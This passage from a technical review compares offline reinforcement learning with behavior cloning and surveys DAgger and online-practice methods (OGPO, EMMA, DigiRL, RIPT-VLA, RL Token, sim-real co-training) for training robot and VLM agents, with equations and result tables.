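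A robot that learns online would try the overrated action, see that it fails and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't do this, so the errors accumulate. In an experiment on a simulated running robot, which Levine and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, performance rose and then fell sharply during offline training. Larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall.

The problem is milder when the recordings contain many different actions in similar states. Google's QT-Opt learned effective robot grasping by ordinary Q-learning on about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. A consistent expert's demonstrations usually show only one action per state, so the problem is more severe with them.

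### Ways to limit the overestimates

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the data. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the recordings. The learner then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$$

The choice of distance between the new policy and the data matters. If the recordings come from random actions, requiring the new policy's probabilities to resemble the old ones forces it to stay nearly random. Requiring only that its actions have a reasonable probability in the data lets it choose the best of those actions every time. Keeping the actions close also keeps the states close, but the guaranteed bound is very loose because it grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

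Conservative Q-learning changes the value estimates instead of the policy. Its objective is

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

where the target is the right side of the Q-learning update, or a version that averages over the policy's own actions. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term pushes down whichever action has the highest estimate and pushes up the recorded one. With ten actions all estimated at 0, the penalty in brackets is 2.3. If the estimate for one unrecorded action rises to 5, the penalty rises to about 5.1. The constant α sets how pessimistic the estimates are. A related approach trains several Q-functions and subtracts a measure of their disagreement.

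Implicit Q-learning avoids unrecorded actions entirely. It trains a second network V(s) to estimate the value of a state from the recorded actions alone:

$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\kappa-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. If κ is 0.5, V is the average over the recorded actions. As κ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best one. In the mug example, the two recorded actions at the last step are worth 1 and 0 and occur equally often, so V is 0.5 with κ = 0.5 and 0.9 with κ = 0.9. The learner thus gets close to the maximum without evaluating an action that nobody took.

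The simplest way to turn values into a policy is to weight the cloning loss. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than what is normal in that state, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

A small β concentrates training on the best recorded actions. With β = 0.3, the command to heat the mug gets 28 times the weight of the command to put it away, so the policy would heat the mug 97% of the time. Levine and colleagues show that this weighting implicitly applies the first remedy, because the resulting policy maximizes Q while staying near the data.

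Advantage weighting is the easiest of these methods to use with a large pretrained model, because it keeps the ordinary loss and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. For a flow-matching robot model, the weight multiplies the squared error. If all recorded actions are equally good, every advantage is zero, every weight is 1, and the method reduces to behavior cloning.

### When is copying the better choice?

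Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two methods mathematically for problems with a finite set of states S and a total reward of at most 1. Their effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded steps. The quality of the data enters through a number C*, the smallest value for which

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a$$

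where d* is how often the best policy takes action a in state s and μ is how often the data contains that pair. Recordings of the best policy itself have C* = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls relative to the best policy are at most

$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\quad\text{offline RL: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

The first term for cloning doesn't contain N, so more data doesn't shrink it. A cloned policy trained on more data copies the recorded mix of actions more closely, including the bad ones. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as the data grows. The table gives the bounds for H = 50 and 1,000 states, with either 5 million or 500 million recorded steps. A shortfall of 0.25 means a success rate 25 percentage points lower.

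| Data | Steps | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C* = 1 | 5 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| C* = 1 | 500 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| C* = 1.01 | 5 million | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| C* = 1.01 | 500 million | 0.25 | 0.01 |

These worst-case limits omit constants, so only their pattern is informative. With perfect expert data, cloning has the better guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on its order of |S|H/N without further assumptions, because no learner has information about states missing from the data. Offline reinforcement learning has the better guarantee when the expert is slightly imperfect and the task is long.

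Real demonstrations probably never have a C* of exactly 1, because people don't act optimally at every step. C* also exceeds 1 if the starting positions in later use differ from those in the recordings.

Kumar and colleagues also identify conditions in which offline reinforcement learning can do better even on expert data. The reward should come only with success, and only a small share of states should be critical, meaning states where the agent has to act as the expert did. Capping a pen is such a task, and a value function could show that the final alignment matters most.

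"When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?" (Kumar et al., 2022) shows that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat behavior cloning on the same amount of expert data, especially on long tasks. This is plausible because noisy data shows the results of many different actions, including mistakes and recoveries. In the paper's experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, offline reinforcement learning often did better than behavior cloning when rewards were sparse or the data was noisy.

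Other experiments have given mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which offline reinforcement learning clearly outperformed behavior cloning on tasks that require joining parts of recordings, and others in which behavior cloning did better on both expert and imperfect data. For one set of dexterous-hand tasks, published comparisons reached opposite conclusions, possibly because the teams tuned the methods differently. Offline reinforcement learning has more settings to tune, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that found behavior cloning preferable when a team can run only a few test attempts.

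The theory also covers only finite sets of states without generalization, whereas a VLM's main strength is generalizing, for example by acting sensibly in a kitchen it hasn't seen. For continuous actions, offline reinforcement learning from expert recordings alone has the same exponential worst case as behavior cloning.

### A value filter inside a VLM

In *VLM Q-Learning*, Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to small VLMs that play card games, move through a grid world and operate web pages. They treated each token of the model's reply as an action, so the Q-function for MoonDream2, a VLM with 1.9 billion parameters, has to evaluate 51,200 actions. The largest of that many independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1 would average about 4.2, compared with 1.54 for ten actions. Most of these tokens never appear in the data, so their estimates are essentially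 random. Training the model directly to choose tokens with high estimated values failed.

Instead, they added a second output layer to the VLM that estimates a value for every token, and used it to filter the ordinary supervised loss:

$$-\sum_j f_j\,\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_j),\qquad f_j=\mathbf{1}\Big\{Q(h_j,a_j)>\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid h_j)\,Q(h_j,k)+\beta\Big\}$$

Here $h_j$ is the VLM's internal representation just before token j. The sum over k is the average value of the tokens the model itself would choose, so the model copies a recorded token only if its estimated value exceeds that average by at least β. Because the filter applies to each token separately, the model can still learn how to write a valid click command from a reply that clicks the wrong button.

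The web experiment used a fixed dataset of about 364,000 steps on 27 clicking tasks. Three small VLMs and xLAM, a language model built for calling software functions, generated the data. For about half of the steps, the researchers started the model's reply with a randomly chosen command, so the dataset contains many irrelevant and invalid actions. MoonDream2 succeeded at none of the tasks before finetuning. The table averages the per-task results over all 27 tasks.

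| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| MoonDream2, before finetuning | 0% |
| MoonDream2, ordinary supervised finetuning | 12.8% |
| MoonDream2, filtered supervised finetuning | 30.6% |
| xLAM, the best source of data | 38.6% |

On a tab-switching task, ordinary finetuning lowered the share of valid commands from 39.8% to 7.0% because the model copied the invalid ones. With the filter, the share rose to 100%.

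The filtered model beat the best model that contributed data on only three tasks, each by a small margin. The method therefore mostly recovered good behavior from a bad mixture rather than discovering better behavior. The experiment also lacks an important comparison with cloning only the successful attempts, which a developer with success labels would normally do.

Grigsby and colleagues warn that uniformly expert data gives the filter little signal because the advantages are close to zero. They recommend switching the filter off for such data, which restores ordinary supervised finetuning. If the value estimates are pure noise, the method amounts to supervised finetuning on random parts of the data, so a failed value function wastes some data but doesn't teach the model bad actions.

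### Rewards from the opening and closing of a gripper

Most robot demonstrations come with, at best, a success label as their only reward. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) derives denser rewards from the recordings. It automatically splits each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, which usually marks the end of a stage such as grasping or releasing, and assigns each segment a goal. In a successful recording, every segment counts as complete. In a failed one, a VLM with 72 billion parameters looks at the first, middle and last images of each segment and judges whether the robot reached the goal.

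Each step then costs a small amount. Steps in a completed segment earn a reward for progress, with a bonus at the end, while a failed segment ends in a penalty. A value network learns from these rewards, and training multiplies the cloning loss on each action by

$$\omega_t=\min\big(e^{A_t},\,20\big)$$

after rescaling the advantages and limiting them to the range from −3 to 3. The best steps therefore count about 400 times as much as the worst. An ordinary cloning loss on the successful demonstrations makes up 40% of the final objective.

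The method calculates an action's advantage from the recorded rewards that followed it, plus the estimated value of a later recorded state, so it never evaluates an action that isn't in the data. Unlike the Q-learning update, it doesn't look for the best continuation, which limits how much it can gain by combining parts of different recordings.

In the main test, the researchers started from a π0.5 model they had finetuned on a limited number of LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

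| Training | All four suites | Long suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, few demonstrations | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| The same model after OGPO | 97.1 | 93.2 |
| Cloning, full set of demonstrations | 96.9 | 92.4 |
| Online reinforcement learning in simulation | 98.0 | 94.0 |

OGPO's 20-point gain is weaker evidence for offline reinforcement learning than it looks, because the comparison changes the training data as well as the objective. OGPO also learns from failed attempts, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many there were or where they came from. If its dataset contained more successful demonstrations than the starting model had seen, those would explain part of the gain. Cloning the full set of demonstrations gave almost the same score as OGPO, so on familiar scenes OGPO mainly made up for a shortage of demonstrations.

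A second experiment trained π0 for 3,000 steps with each method. OGPO reached 93.6% on the Spatial suite and 92.3% on Goal, 13.6 and 11.1 points more than cloning. But a fully trained π0, listed for comparison, scores 96.8% and 95.8% with cloning alone, so the gains may mostly reflect faster learning.

The better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers disturbed the robot for 20 consecutive steps at a random point in each attempt, which pushes it off the recorded path much as its own errors would. When they reversed the gripper's commands, so that it dropped what it held, π0.5 succeeded 76.8% of the time after cloning the full set and 87.7% after OGPO. With random noise in the actions, the rates were 86.6% and 96.2%. OGPO gave no such gain when the camera was moved (62.8% for cloning and 61.5% for OGPO), as expected of a method that addresses policy-induced shift and not perception.

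The success rate depends on the balance between the two losses. On the Goal suite, it was 82.5% with 40% of the weight on the advantage-weighted loss, 92.3% with 60% and 86.8% with 70%. In simulation, a developer can find the best balance by running test attempts. On a real robot, those attempts take many more hours, and the loss on held-out demonstrations is a poor predictor of success.

OGPO saves computation. Training on all four suites took about 68 hours on four consumer GPUs, while an online method took about 175 hours on eight data-center GPUs for a single suite. But OGPO's segmentation may not suit tasks such as wiping a table, where the gripper doesn't open or close between stages.

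### Offline methods compared with plain cloning

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison across eight simulated control tasks, including parking a car, inserting a peg and hammering a nail with a robotic hand. The policies are small networks that receive exact positions instead of images, so the results may not apply to VLMs. Each task has an expert dataset and a general one, which adds imperfect and random behavior and contains 6 to 56 times as many steps.

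Behavior cloning and Diffusion Policy used only the expert data, while the offline reinforcement learning methods also used the imperfect data. The offline methods were conservative Q-learning; TD3+BC, which maximizes Q while penalizing distance from the recorded action; and EDP, a diffusion policy with a value function. The table gives success rates in percent over five training runs with 50 attempts each.

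| Task | Behavior cloning | Conservative Q-learning | TD3+BC | Diffusion Policy | EDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 79.6 | 30.0 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Parking | 96.4 | 25.2 | 93.6 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| Sweeping a block | 76.0 | 4.0 | 38.8 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| Closing a box | 54.8 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| Inserting a peg | 66.4 | 1.6 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
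| Hammering | 96.0 | 50.8 | 97.6 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Relocating a ball | 70.8 | 2.4 | 41.6 | 67.2 | 44.0 |
| Average | 71.8 | 15.5 | 63.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 |

On average, ignoring the imperfect data worked as well as or better than using it for offline reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' result for noisy data, but the two studies used different amounts of data and different rewards. Yang and colleagues derived their rewards from automatic text labels that describe whether each action was good, and these labels may make poor rewards. Conservative Q-learning did so badly that its settings or its rewards probably didn't suit these tasks. The researchers were also comparing these methods with their own.

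Their method uses the same labels without turning them into rewards. They train a small language model to predict the label for a state and an action. A label might be "Align the peg to the hole", followed by a judgment of the action and a suggested correction. They then freeze this model and add a term to the cloning loss that penalizes the policy if its action makes the expert's label less likely. The language model learns from the imperfect data what bad actions look like, but the policy never copies them. This raised the average from 71.8% to 79.2% for behavior cloning and from 79.1% to 82.6% for Diffusion Policy.

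Copying only the good data also worked well, and it can beat learning a value function. In a separate test on two of the tasks, the researchers kept only stretches of the general dataset with at least ten consecutive actions labeled good. Behavior cloning on these stretches succeeded 94.7% of the time at sweeping and 84.7% at closing the box, compared with 38.8% and 56.8% for TD3+BC. The labels come from hand-written rules about distances and gripper positions, so this method works only where someone can write such rules.

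### If every demonstration succeeds

None of these three studies used only successful demonstrations. *VLM Q-Learning* and *OGPO* show that a value function can help when the data mixes good and bad attempts, but not that it improves on cloning when every demonstration is successful, as in the datasets most robot teams finetune on.

Successful demonstrations still differ, mainly in speed. With γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the start and a success after 150 steps is worth 0.22, so a value function would favor the faster demonstration. This could help with idle starts like those in Cowling's recordings, but it could also do harm by giving less weight to the slow corrections that made deliberate demonstrations useful.

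Failed attempts have often already been recorded, as in DROID and AndroidControl. Behavior cloning can't use most of this data, so it is the natural place to test offline reinforcement learning. A fair test would finetune the same VLM with the same number of updates in three ways: cloning the successes, cloning the successes with advantage weights, and cloning both successes and failures with advantage weights. Comparing the first two would show whether rewards help when every demonstration succeeds, and comparing the last two would show how much the failures add.

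## How much does data from the agent's own attempts add?

An agent that keeps acting while it trains can try actions that nobody recorded, and its attempts include the states its own mistakes lead to. To learn from these attempts, it also needs a signal that separates good actions from bad ones, which can come from a person, a language model, a better policy or a simple check for success.

### DAgger

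DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets its signal from the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations with behavior cloning.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the states and the expert's answers to the dataset, and train the policy on all the data so far.
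5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

When the household agent picks up a pan instead of a mug, the expert answers "put the pan on the counter" in step 3, and the next policy trains on that answer. The agent still follows its own choices during the attempt, so the recordings also cover what happens after the mistake. The dataset keeps the answers from earlier rounds because a policy trained only on its latest mistakes could forget how to avoid older ones. If the policy can fit the expert's answers, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

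Step 3 is the hard part because it needs an expert who is available during training and can say what to do in unusual situations. A planner or a language model can do this thousands of times, but a person can't easily say in seven numbers how a robot's hand should move while the policy is moving it. Robot teams therefore often let a person take over the controls when the policy goes wrong, and train on the corrections.

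### EMMA's language-model expert

Yang and colleagues applied DAgger to their household agent, EMMA, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the expert. This language model can't see images, but ALFWorld's simulator keeps a record of objects, their locations and what the agent is holding, and software can turn that record into a text description. One round goes like this:

1. EMMA attempts the task from camera images, for at most 30 steps. Its starting weights come from a model that cloned the rule-based planner.
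2. Software replays the attempt in the text version of the house.
3. One copy of the language model, the critic, reads the replay and writes a comment on it. Its prompt includes an example in which an agent examines the same stove burner four times, and the comment advises a different action whenever the agent is stuck in a loop.
4. Another copy, the actor, reads up to three stored comments and gives the action it would take at each step EMMA reached.
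5. EMMA trains on the image, its own action and the actor's action, and the next round begins.

For step 5, the researchers replaced the cloning loss with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. With a* for the expert's action, a for EMMA's own and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the cloned model that EMMA started from, the loss at one step is

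$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*\mid o)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more likely and EMMA's own action less likely, compared with the cloned model. If the two actions are the same, the terms cancel and the step has no effect on the weights. Training therefore concentrates on the steps where EMMA and the expert disagree, whereas plain cloning weights all steps equally. The constant β is 0.1, which lets EMMA move far from the cloned model. Tripling the probability of the expert's action and cutting that of EMMA's own to a third lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.59, so the pressure to change continues.

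The table gives success rates in percent on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. The cloned model is InstructBLIP, EMMA's base VLM, finetuned on the planner's demonstrations. Template instructions follow the fixed wording used in training. Free-form instructions come from crowd workers and contain many verbs and objects that the templates lack.

| Task | Cloned, template | EMMA, template | Cloned, free-form | EMMA, free-form |
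|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 50 | 71 | 0 | 72 |
| Clean and place | 26 | 94 | 3 | 65 |
| Heat and place | 23 | 85 | 0 | 72 |
| Cool and place | 6 | 83 | 0 | 56 |
| Look at an object in light | 17 | 88 | 0 | 67 |
| Place two objects | 0 | 67 | 0 | 76 |
| All tasks | 22 | 82 | 1 | 68 |

### Is the comparison fair?

The cloned model was trained on 15,247 demonstrations. The paper's figure of "170K expert demonstrations" is the number of image-and-text pairs in them.

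A bigger problem is that the two models copied different experts. The planner has complete information, while the language model works from a description of what the agent has found so far, so it has to search. An agent with only a camera can imitate searching far better than it can imitate actions based on information it can't see. Cloning recordings of the language model's own runs and running DAgger with the planner as the expert would separate the effects, but Yang and colleagues report neither. The 60-point gap therefore mixes the value of EMMA's own attempts with the value of a more suitable expert.

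In other experiments, a version of EMMA that skipped the cloning stage did only slightly worse than the full version and still beat every cloned VLM, so the 15,247 demonstrations added little once EMMA was learning from labeled attempts. Removing the critic's comments or replacing DPO with the ordinary loss lowered success considerably. This suggests that label quality and the choice of loss account for part of the gain.

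The free-form results support the same conclusion. EMMA trained only on template instructions, so its attempts contained no unfamiliar wording. When the wording changed, it still kept most of its success, while the cloned model lost nearly all of its own. Practice at recovering from mistakes doesn't obviously teach a model new words. The researchers think EMMA inherited its ability to handle them from the language model.

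EMMA needs only images after training, but during training its expert needs the simulator's internal record, which a real kitchen doesn't have. A second model could describe the camera images instead, but its errors would carry over into the expert's answers. The number of attempts is also unclear, because the paper gives 12 rounds of up to 30 steps but not the number of training tasks.

### Phone agents and an automatic judge

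In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did not use an expert to label each step. They started from AutoUI, a VLM with about 1.3 billion parameters that had learned to copy human phone demonstrations, and let it attempt tasks on emulated Android phones. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each attempt had succeeded, with an average error rate of 2.8% against human judges.

Two small value networks then estimated the chance of success, one from the instruction alone and the other from the current screen. Training used only the steps that had brought the agent closer to success, taken from attempts that had succeeded against expectation. The policy was trained to imitate those steps and then made new attempts.

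On shopping tasks, such as finding a headset on a particular website, success rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. On more general tasks it rose from 14.6% to 71.9%. These results are for small 2024 models, and today's agents are far more capable, but the comparisons between training methods are still informative. The full procedure used about 500 attempts by the cloned model and 1,000 by the model as it improved. When all 1,500 came from the cloned model, success reached only 45.8% on shopping and 62.8% on general tasks. So for the same number of attempts, collecting 1,000 of them from the improving model added about 21 percentage points on shopping and 9 on general tasks.

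Much of the gain didn't require value networks. Cloning the successful attempts and collecting new ones, over and over, gave 57.8% and 61.5%.

The way the failures changed fits the theory of policy-induced shift. A model trained only on human demonstrations switched on voice input by accident during one task and never exited it. Training on the model's own attempts reduced failures to recover from mistakes more consistently than any other kind of failure.

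Bai and colleagues also trained an agent on attempts from June 1 to 3, then compared two copies of it from June 7 to 11. The copy with frozen weights slowly got worse as websites and apps changed, while the copy that kept training maintained its performance. A program could replace the judge on tasks where it can check the result, such as the generated tasks that developers now favor.

### Success as the only signal

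Robot policies can learn from the same kind of verdict. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies in simulation on nothing but success or failure. Their method, RIPT-VLA, runs the policy K times from the same starting scene, scores each attempt $R_k$ as 1 or 0, and compares it with the average of the others:

$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j$$

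If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Training makes the actions of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, the method maximizes

$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where r is the probability of an attempt under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that made it. With ε = 0.2, a successful attempt earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely.

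When all the attempts from a scene succeed or all fail, every advantage A is zero, so RIPT-VLA discards the group and draws another scene. It cannot learn from a task the policy never completes until demonstrations have raised the success rate above zero.

The most striking result is for a small policy with 20 million parameters. It had learned a task from 50 demonstrations in one simulated scene, then got a single demonstration of the same goal in a new layout, which is easier than learning a new task. In the best of five such scene pairs, the policy succeeded 3.5% of the time with cloning and 97.2% after RIPT-VLA, which used at most 15 rounds of 160 attempts, or about 2,400, not counting discarded groups. When the goal changed and the scene stayed the same, three demonstrations gave 0.7% with cloning and 59.7% after RIPT-VLA.

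For a model that already did well, there was little left to gain. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, went from 96.7% to 97.5% on LIBERO.

### A better policy as the teacher

A verdict at the end of an attempt doesn't identify the step that went wrong. If a stronger model for the same task already exists, it can judge every step, as the expert does in DAgger. In *VLA-OPD*, Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a robot model trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student attempts the task in simulation, and at each step the teacher gives the probability it would assign to the student's action, without carrying anything out. The student's reward is

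$$r_t=-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

which is negative when the student is more confident in an action than the teacher is. Averaged over the student's actions, it is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL divergence.

The direction of this comparison matters when the teacher is unsure. Suppose the teacher gives 50% probability each to going around a cup on the left and on the right. Under the reverse version, a student that always goes left gets a tolerable average penalty of 0.69. Under the forward version, which averages over the teacher's actions, the penalty would be infinite, so the student has to copy the teacher's 50/50 split. On one simulated task, the reverse version improved steadily, while the forward version's success rate fell by more than half early in training. Standard DAgger, which copies only the teacher's top choice,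 ended with the lowest success rate.

The students were copies of OpenVLA-OFT finetuned on one demonstration per LIBERO task. They succeeded 48.9% of the time before training on their own attempts and 87.4% after, compared with 93.9% for the teacher. On the Long suite, success rose from 17.3% to 78.9% in about 50 updates. That is 3,200 attempts if the batch size of 64 refers to single attempts, or 25,600 if it refers to groups of eight.

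Cloning still does better when demonstrations are plentiful. Kim and colleagues got 97.1% from the same kind of model with 50 demonstrations per task. The comparison also doesn't count the attempts used to train the teacher.

Learning from the student's own states also reduced forgetting. As cloning improved performance on the target tasks, success on four tasks outside the training set fell sharply, sometimes to nearly zero. Training with the teacher's labels or with ordinary reinforcement learning mostly preserved success on those four tasks. Garg and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mixed a model's own rollouts into its finetuning data.

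### Practice on real robots

Real attempts take an operator's time, so they are harder to collect than simulated ones. Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train its model π*0.6 on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections together. According to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a value function first estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than expected. The whole model then trains on all the data, with an indicator that marks the high-advantage actions. The robot collects more data with the new model, and the cycle repeats. RECAP more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions in a given time, on long tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

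*RL Token*, from the same company, aims to improve one short and difficult part of a task within hours. The researchers first finetuned the model π0.6 on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task. They also trained a small network to compress its internal features into a single vector, the RL token. Then they froze the large model and trained two small networks on the robot. The critic estimates the value Q of an action chunk, and the actor adjusts the chunk ã that the frozen model proposes. The actor minimizes

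$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

so it moves away from the proposal only where the critic predicts a benefit. Removing the second term hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take control during the attempt. The method needed 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. On a screw-driving task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The robot could already plug in a charger or an Ethernet cable fairly reliably, and the critical part of those tasks became about three times faster.

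On the Ethernet task, DAgger, which here means finetuning on the human corrections, reached a success rate similar to that of reinforcement learning. It gained much less speed because it can't be faster than the people it copies. After reinforcement learning, half of the insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also pressed and wiggled the plug when it caught, which no demonstration shows. Finetuning on corrections might be enough for a team that only needs the cable plugged in, but a team that needs speed would benefit from reinforcement learning.

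### Losing skill when practice begins

Online training can make a policy worse before it makes it better. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the value function. Offline training keeps value estimates deliberately low, so data from the robot's first attempts can look better than it is by comparison. The policy then moves toward that data and loses abilities it had.

Their remedy adds a warm-up between offline and online training. The policy makes a small number of attempts, and the value function trains on these and the demonstrations together. Its training data therefore includes states the policy reaches before it is used for any online updates. During online training, the method samples several candidate actions from the policy at each stored state. If the candidates' average value exceeds the stored action's, the policy copies only the candidates above that average.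 Otherwise, it copies the stored action. In simulation, four tasks took an average of 13,500 steps to reach 80% success, compared with 20,000 without the warm-up.

On a real arm, the researchers tried six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer. Behavior cloning succeeded 45.0% of the time on average. Their policy succeeded 48.3% of the time before online training and 98.3% after it, with no human corrections. The average number of steps fell from 115 to 39. The offline stages added about 3 points over behavior cloning, and the online stage added another 50, which suggests that on these tasks the policy needed new experience rather than a better way to use the demonstrations.

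### Practice in simulation, with real recordings as an anchor

A robot can also practice in simulation and work in the real world, provided that it doesn't learn habits that suit only the simulator. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, addressed this by keeping real demonstrations in the loss. They finetuned a model on 20 to 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, and then trained it in simulation on

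$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}(\text{real demonstrations})$$

The table gives success rates in percent on a real robot arm, averaged over four tasks: placing an object in a bowl, pushing the cube that the instruction names, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
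| The same, then practice in simulation | 64.0 | 66.1 |

The practiced model's advantage may simply reflect having seen more simulated data. To check, the researchers used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to record about 160,000 simulated steps of opening the drawer, roughly the simulation budget of their own method. π0.5 trained by behavior cloning on these steps and the same 20 real demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time, while the version that practiced succeeded 65% of the time. A similar test on the bowl task gave 75.0% and 81.3%, so the advantage varies a lot between tasks. The drawer figures rest on only 10 attempts per test session. Still, this comparison comes closest among these studies to holding the amount of data fixed. It doesn't separate the benefit of the model's own attempts from that of a reward, since the cloned version had neither.

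Leaving out all the real demonstrations reduced success on the bowl task to 6.3%. Varying the textures of the simulated table and background raised the success rate of a policy trained only in simulation to just 10.9%.

### What the attempts cost

The methods need very different kinds of supervision. The table lists what replaces the expert's recordings and how many attempts each method used.

| Work | Signal | Attempts |
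|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, simulated house | a language model's action at each step | 12 rounds on an unstated number of tasks |
| Bai and colleagues, emulated phones | a VLM's verdict on success | about 1,500 |
| Tan and colleagues, simulated arm | the simulator's success check | about 2,400 in the one-demonstration test |
| Zhong and colleagues, simulated arm | a stronger policy's action probabilities | 3,200 to 25,600 on the Long suite |
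| Xu and colleagues, real arms | a person's verdict and occasional corrections | 400 to 1,000 per task |
| Shi and colleagues, simulation before a real arm | the simulator's reward, plus real demonstrations | about 160,000 simulated steps for the drawer |

Success is easy to detect in a simulator but hard to detect elsewhere. Detection errors do the most harm early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a judge mislabels 3% of successes as failures and 3% of failures as successes. If the policy succeeds on 5% of attempts, 37% of the attempts that the judge passes are actually failures. If the policy succeeds on half of its attempts, only 3% are.

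Collecting attempts also takes more robot time than the length of the recorded data suggests. In the Ethernet experiment, collecting 5 minutes of data on the critical part took about 40 minutes in total. The 2,400 attempts that Tan and colleagues ran in simulation would take a real robot 20 hours at 30 seconds each, not counting the time needed to put the objects back.

Failed attempts also wear out hardware and can be dangerous. On the Ethernet task, a variant of the RL token method in which the actor wasn't given the frozen model's proposal reached the same final performance but failed much more often during training. Those extra failures hardly matter in simulation, but they could break connectors on a real robot.

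### Imitation first, then practice in simulation

Kyle Vedder argued in 2026 for pretraining by imitation, then reinforcement learning in simulation. Experiments by Shi and colleagues support this order. When they skipped the task-specific cloning stage and trained the pretrained π0.5 directly by reinforcement learning, with a cloning loss alongside, it never learned the bowl task, even after several million simulated steps. Cloning only the real demonstrations first didn't help either, because the policy still failed in the simulator and earned no reward. Practice in simulation starts to work once the policy has learned from demonstrations to succeed occasionally, and additional attempts are then easy to collect.

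The main objection is that someone has to build the simulator first. Shi and colleagues matched the camera's viewpoint by hand, tuned the simulated arm until its path stayed within about 2 cm of the real arm's, and wrote a separate reward function for each task. Their simulator handles only rigid objects, so a robot can't use it to practice folding a shirt.

Precision is another weak point of practice in simulation. Simulated practice raised real success from 32.5% to 42.5% on putting a 2 cm peg into a 2.25 cm hole, while Zhang and colleagues reached 100% on inserting a USB plug by practicing on the real arm. The tasks and robot setups differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But errors in simulated contact should matter most when a fraction of a millimeter determines success.

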